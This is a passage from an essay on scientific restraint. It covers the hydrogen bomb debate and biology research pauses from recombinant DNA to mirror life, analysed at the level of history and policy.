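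Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors. This was a useful safeguard because the committee had concluded that nobody could be confident that a design worked without testing it. A country could cheat in secret for a while, but it would probably have to reveal itself before it had a reliable weapon, and America would still have its atomic bombs. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", as Polenberg (2002) records in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

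Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, so the United States would become a second-class power at best if it did not. President Truman ordered a major programme in early 1950. The Americans tested their first true hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one three years later.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, asks in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice, and concludes that the committee was basically right. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested its bomb of August 1953, which used some fusion and had a yield of a few hundred kilotons. By then the United States would have had a fission bomb at least as powerful. It would have detected the Soviet test at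 once and started its own crash programme, with better computers and more experimental results than it had in 1950.

| World | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

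In the worst of these worlds, the Soviet test comes between five months before the American one and two months after it. York argues that even a Soviet lead of a few months would not have mattered much, because going from a test to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States could produce them faster. In the most probable world, the Soviet bomb arrives later than it did in reality, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed. York also sees a small chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have agreed to prevent the weapon.

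Several parts of York's argument are open to dispute. He thought fallout from Mike might have helped the Soviet designers, but Soviet scientists later denied learning anything useful from it. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* calls Andrei Sakharov's account of how Soviet scientists reached the decisive design puzzling, and reports that declassified documents show how strongly Fuchs was connected with hydrogen bomb research. If they owed that design partly to Fuchs or would soon have found it themselves, York's most probable world is less probable. His worst case also assumes that Soviet scientists would have gone no faster than they did, and that American officials would have reacted promptly to the 1953 test.

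Sakharov, the best-known designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have pressed ahead in both cases (quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*). The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* also says that they needed no persuasion to build the weapon. York himself notes that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, after years of study.

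This testimony weakens the case made by the committee's majority, who hoped to lead by example. It does little to weaken York's, because he already assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead and argues that the United States could have waited safely even so. Fermi and Rabi proposed a mutual pledge that each side could check by watching for tests, and the testimony weakens their case less than the majority's but more than York's. Sakharov knew the programme from inside, but in 1949 he was a young physicist, not one of Stalin's advisers, and he was discussing an American renunciation rather than a mutual pledge. Nobody offered such a pledge, so nobody knows how Stalin or his successors would have answered it.

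Sakharov also used the pre-emptive argument. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, he justified his work by the danger of an American monopoly, as his American counterparts justified theirs by the danger of a Soviet one. Each side was right that the other was working on the bomb, but that does not show whether either would have stopped if the other had offered to.

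Oppenheimer changed his mind in 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that was likely to work. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* says that he did so largely because he now thought a Soviet bomb inevitable. The new design did make a Soviet bomb more likely, since another group could find it too. But he made his remark about going ahead with what is "technically sweet" while testifying about this same change of mind. His forecast and his admiration for the design both favoured building the bomb, and he may not have been able to tell how much each had influenced him.

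### What the case shows about the premises

The inevitability premise was mostly true of the physics but much less reliable for the weapon. Several groups found that fission releases neutrons within weeks of each other, but Germany never came close to a bomb despite having some of the same knowledge and a strong motive. A weapon also required a government willing to divert a large part of its industry. The Soviet Union eventually did so under pressure from the American bomb, which its supporters had justified by pointing to Germany. It is therefore hard to predict what a rival's government will build from what its scientists know.

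The case is a less clear test of whether it is better to be first. Being first would have been very valuable if Germany had been close to a bomb, but Germany was not. The American lead prevented a Soviet monopoly that might otherwise have come some years later, but it also helped bring on the Soviet crash programme that ended the lead. A defender of going first can argue that Stalin with the only atomic bomb would have been worse than what happened, while a critic can argue that without Hiroshima both countries might have reached the bomb later and under other leaders. Neither can prove it, because both claims depend on when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without an American example. York's comparison is easier to defend, because a country that already had hundreds of atomic bombs had less to lose by waiting.

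The permission premise became important only after the German threat had gone. Until then, Rotblat could say that his work would make the outcome better. By December 1944 the project was so large that his departure did not noticeably delay it, so the premise would have allowed him to stay. He left because he no longer had a reason he could accept for taking part, which is closer to the complicity view than to any calculation of consequences. Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. The petition had no effect either. Someone who judges such choices only by their results has little basis for preferring either man's decision.

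As for the wide-adoption claim, the number of people who have to keep a secret depends on how many know it. By April 1939 physicists in several countries could detect the neutrons from fission, so one refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Most of the laboratories that he and his friends approached supported it, and it failed partly because nobody had told Joliot-Curie how many of the others had agreed. A year later only Americans had an accurate figure for carbon, and they could withhold it without anyone else's consent, however much or little it would have helped the Germans. Preventing the hydrogen bomb altogether required Soviet agreement, but if York is right, the United States could safely have delayed its own work alone.

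## Research pauses in biology

Biologists have agreed several times to the kind of restraint that Szilard failed to arrange among physicists in 1939. A few biologists have gone ahead with work that many colleagues opposed. The cases differ in how many people could do the work and how many of them held back.

| Research | Who could do it | Who held back | How long | Who went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
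| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories in several countries | Nearly all of them, as far as anyone knows | July 1974 to February 1975 | Nobody known |
| Making H5N1 influenza more transmissible | A few specialist laboratories | About 40 researchers, including both leading teams | January 2012 to January 2013 | Nobody known |
| Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Laboratories in many countries | Those that needed American federal money | October 2014 to December 2017 | Laboratories with other funding were free to |
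| Horsepox synthesis | Probably several laboratories | There was no agreement | – | A Canadian team, whose work became public in 2017 |
| Editing embryos to make babies | Many laboratories | Almost everyone | Until November 2018 | He Jiankui in China |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Several of the researchers closest to it | Since December 2024 | Nobody known |

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s researchers learned to put it into bacteria, and some worried that a common gut bacterium might carry cancer genes or produce a toxin as a result. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They replaced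 the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments, and kept a few experiments off limits.

The signatories asked everyone to stop at the same time and for a limited period, which weakened the argument that rivals would overtake anyone who paused. They included inventors of the technique, who had a great deal to lose by waiting, and they had the standing that Szilard lacked. The pause caused little delay, since by 1978 researchers had used the method to make human insulin in bacteria. It gave scientists time to agree on safeguards against accidents, but they deliberately left biological weapons out of their meeting.

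The public argument continued after Asilomar. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stich (1978) criticised three arguments that he kept hearing. One was that scientists should be free to study whatever they like. Stich objected that this would allow a researcher to test plutonium on small children, and he noticed that opponents of the research brought up the argument to refute it more often than defenders of the research used it. Another was that any chance of catastrophe, however small, justified a ban. Stich replied that this would rule out almost all research, and that a ban might itself lead to catastrophe, for example if a changing climate caused a famine that altered crops could have prevented.

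The third argument was that scientists should not move genes across natural barriers between species. Stich saw little reason to think this wrong in itself, because then making bacteria that produce insulin would be wrong even if the bacteria had no bad effects. He took more seriously the claim that we should stop an activity unless we are fairly sure that it is very unlikely to end in disaster, but he objected that this principle ignores the benefits.

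He preferred to divide an accident into steps. For an epidemic to occur, someone must make a harmful bacterium, and it must then escape, survive outside the laboratory and compete with natural bacteria. If the chance of escape is 1 in 100 and the chance of survival after an escape is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an epidemic is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the other two steps are certain. Researchers can measure those two chances by experiment, so they can put a limit on the risk without settling every dispute. This method is less useful for assessing deliberate misuse, because an attacker can release the bacterium.

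Stich also discussed people who wanted to stop the research because a future tyrant might misuse it. He denied that people will do whatever is technically possible, "no matter what the moral price", and pointed out that we have long known how to breed animals but do not breed people as we breed dairy cattle. Several countries did sterilise people by force in the twentieth century in the hope of improving the population, which weakens his example. Stich also found it odd that people who expected institutions to fail at preventing misuse trusted the same institutions to enforce a ban on research. But enforcing a ban can be easier than preventing misuse if only a few laboratories can make a discovery and many people could use it afterwards.

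Stich concluded that a rule against doing harm cannot settle whether to ban research until we know which baseline to use for judging harm. If we assume that the research will otherwise continue, a ban harms the patients the research would have cured. If we assume that it won't, a ban harms nobody, and going ahead harms the people who die in an accident. This is his most useful point for the pre-emptive argument, because the inevitability premise supplies the first baseline. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the forecast that someone else will do the research is sound.

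### Bird flu

H5N1 is an avian influenza virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with recorded infections. In autumn 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers reporting that they had made it transmissible through the air between mammals. A US biosecurity advisory board recommended withholding key details. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. Rappert (2014), in *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, puts the number of participants at 40.

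The pause covered new experiments but not the two finished papers. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) explain in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that officials told the board in March 2012 that removing details would trigger export controls, and that sharing them only with people who needed them was not feasible. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and was split over Fouchier's. Both came out in full that year, while the pause was still in effect.

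During the pause, the American government issued a policy that covered 15 pathogens and toxins and required researchers to assess risks and benefits, but did not say how to measure them. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the board, say that the underlying scientific and ethical disputes remained unresolved and that papers on similar experiments appeared after the pause ended. Douglas cites the pause as evidence of scientists' influence, but it also shows that scientists can stop work for a year and make little use of the time.

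When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they argued that a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. A pause in research would not stop such a virus from evolving. But a natural virus might differ from the laboratory one, so the argument depends on how much studying the laboratory virus would reveal about natural ones. Defenders of the work say it helps health officials decide which natural viruses to watch. The philosopher Heather Douglas told New Humanist in 2022 that she had yet to hear of an actual application to public health.

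### American money and its limits

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as greater transmissibility. In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents, including some with anthrax and H5N1. That October the government paused federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*). During the pause, the advisory board concluded that nobody should conduct some studies because their risks outweighed their benefits.

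The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and issued guidance on how to decide which projects to fund. The pause had lasted three times as long as the voluntary one, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) point out in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that such restrictions did not apply to research in other countries or research funded by other sources. The pause also didn't produce agreement about the risk. Some experts calculated that a serious accident was likely in the near future, while others put the chance near zero.

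In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. It stopped 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) adopted a permanent policy. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. If a project only *might* meet that definition, an independent body must review it first. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspended projects would stay paused until it had set its own detailed requirements.

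In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, welcomes the policy and says it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has also argued for stricter control, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

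The policy still does not ban privately funded research. It calls for a group of officials to look into further rules or legislation. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous work funded by others. Institutions without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight.

### Horsepox and the edited babies

Such funding rules can miss privately funded work like the horsepox project. A pharmaceutical company paid for the project and a team at the University of Alberta carried it out, so even the American policy of 2026 would not have stopped it. The team wanted to show that the synthesis was possible and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The researchers also thought that a synthesis of this kind was inevitable and that governments should face that fact. Critics replied that vaccine developers already had safer options, and that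 a demonstration could help someone trying to recreate smallpox.

Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2018 whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Other groups could probably have done the work, and some may have decided against it. If so, the team's good intentions offer little reassurance. The same problem arose with publication. Two leading journals turned the paper down before a third accepted it in January 2018. Imperiale and Casadevall note that scientists can now also post papers online before review, so a result might become public even if every careful journal refused it.

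He Jiankui's case tested a much stronger norm, the wide agreement against editing embryos to make babies. In November 2018, the Shenzhen biophysicist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to be first, which is close to the first-discoverer premise. But New Humanist reports that he had forged the ethical approval for his experiment, so he was a poor example of the careful pioneer that the premise requires.

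The organisers of a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong condemned the experiment within days. In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium in which governments would promise to forbid the making of edited babies for a fixed period. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December, and China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but his country's health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead.

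One defection therefore did not end the restraint. That defection may have been easier to recover from than the release of a pathogen would be, because the direct risks fell on a few children and their descendants. A norm that most people follow can still prevent most of the harm if each breach does limited damage. This is not true of a self-spreading organism, because a single release may be enough to cause widespread harm.

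### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things almost always build proteins from the left-handed form of amino acids and use the right-handed form of sugars. A mirror organism would have all its molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check, might not recognise mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

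In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries set out these risks in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the signatories included George Church, Esvelt's former adviser, and scientists who had received a $3 million US government grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. Two other signatories, Adamala and Glass, write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started working towards a mirror cell around 2018, and describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who rarely call for a ban.

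These researchers were well placed to make the pre-emptive argument that someone would eventually build a mirror cell, so a careful laboratory should do it first. But going first would have done little to reduce the harm. WHO thinks it would be extremely hard to develop and distribute treatments for people, and probably impossible to protect every threatened species. A careful group that went first would therefore risk nearly as much harm as a reckless one, and on the earlier comparison of *p* with *M*/*R*, going first makes sense only if the rival is almost certain to succeed. Nobody can be that certain now, because WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments.

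Scientific bodies mostly agreed with the warning but disagreed about how strict a ban to recommend. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct, with voluntary promises from scientists and funders that could prepare the way for government action.

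In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. The board's brief, which UNU published, distinguishes mirror organisms from single mirror molecules, which it considers low-risk and which may make longer-lasting drugs. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against such research by September 2026.

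### Why it may be easier to stop early

When only a few groups are close to a discovery, few people have to agree to a pause, and they are likely to know each other. They also have less to give up. Nobody sells a product made with mirror bacteria, and few careers depend on creating them. In the H5N1 dispute, by contrast, two teams had already finished their work and wanted credit for it. If a pause starts early, nobody can yet point to a rival who is months from success.

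The number of capable groups matters even more when restraint has to last. Suppose each capable group has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in any year. With three groups, the chance that all of them keep it for ten years is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. With 30 groups, the chance is about 55 per cent for one year and 0.2 per cent for ten. An agreement on mirror life may have to last indefinitely, so it would be safer if the number of groups able to break it stayed small. For this reason, some scientists want to avoid making certain components that would make a mirror cell much easier to build, even though the components are not alive.

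A disadvantage of stopping early is that people have less evidence that the danger is real. At a workshop described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, organisers asked participants whether research aimed at creating mirror organisms should be prohibited at this stage. In response, 27 per cent said yes, 31 per cent said no and 42 per cent were unsure, although 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. The essay *Mirror Life*, which draws on a 2025 article in *Nature*, argues that banning research outright would confuse "a speculative future with the reality of the present". It recommends building safeguards and watching developments closely instead.

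*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a report by the research organisation RAND, replies that monitoring may not work, because there are few reliable early warning signs and containment could become impossible as soon as someone succeeds. This is a good reason to forbid attempts to build a mirror organism, but a weaker reason to ban work on mirror molecules, most of which is far from producing anything alive.

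The restraint on mirror life has not yet been tested, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in the two years after the warning. The case is better evidence that experts can change their minds before a race begins than that an agreement would hold once success was near.

### Moving abroad, losing knowledge and cheating

Opponents of restrictions often say that the research will move elsewhere, and some of it does. The legal scholar Hank Greely told New Humanist that a stem-cell researcher should leave South Dakota, where work on human embryonic stem cells was a crime, for California, where the state was paying for it. The American pause of 2014 left an obvious gap, because laboratories in other countries do much of the world's gain-of-function research. The H5N1 pause covered researchers in several countries, including both leading teams, so none of them could have continued with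 a clear conscience by moving. Moving is also harder when the work needs an unusual laboratory and years of funding, as creating mirror life probably would.

The American policy of 2026 tries to limit relocation by attaching conditions to federal money spent abroad and forbidding its use in "countries of concern", which officials had yet to list. This prevents American funders from paying for dangerous work in those countries, but gives the countries no reason to stop it themselves. RAND recommends involving rival scientific powers, above all China, because an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The international group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations for governments, already includes several members from Chinese institutions.

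The worry about lost knowledge has more support when restrictions are broad or vague. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid virology because of the continuing dispute, which could leave fewer experts to respond to the next outbreak. Critics ask why half of the projects suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the new rules will weaken preparation for outbreaks.

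Heather Douglas argues that bans should be precise, public and open to challenge. Her example of one that wasn't is from 1996, when the US Congress forbade its public health agency to use certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency took this as a ban on all research into gun violence, and Congress did not correct the misunderstanding until 2018. Stich's account of recombinant DNA gives another reason for precision. The decisive step came from research on enzymes that scientists had considered rather dull, so anyone trying to prevent the discovery would have had to stop most of molecular biology.

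A narrow restriction can hold back much less research. The 1974 letter postponed particular experiments for seven months. A ban on mirror organisms would leave researchers free to study mirror molecules, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough of those for medicine without mirror bacteria. Scientists would still lose the chance to learn things they could learn only from a living mirror cell, but the signatories who had hoped to build one thought the ban was worth that loss.

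Cheating is the hardest problem for a research pause. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly because some officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have corrected them. In He Jiankui's case, several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not report him to the authorities, and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. Scientists who want credit eventually reveal their work, but a military laboratory has no such motive.

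Asking researchers to report on themselves has identified very little dangerous research. Rappert found that journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review, and that Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as open to misuse and rejected none of them for that reason. These figures could mean that dangerous research is rare or that reviewers seldom recognise it. The American policy of 2026 also relies on scientists to declare whether their work is dangerous, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

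*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, recommends that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Governments could also watch for the large budgets and specialised staff that work on mirror life now requires. Budgets and staff will become less reliable signs if the parts become cheaper and more laboratories learn to make them.
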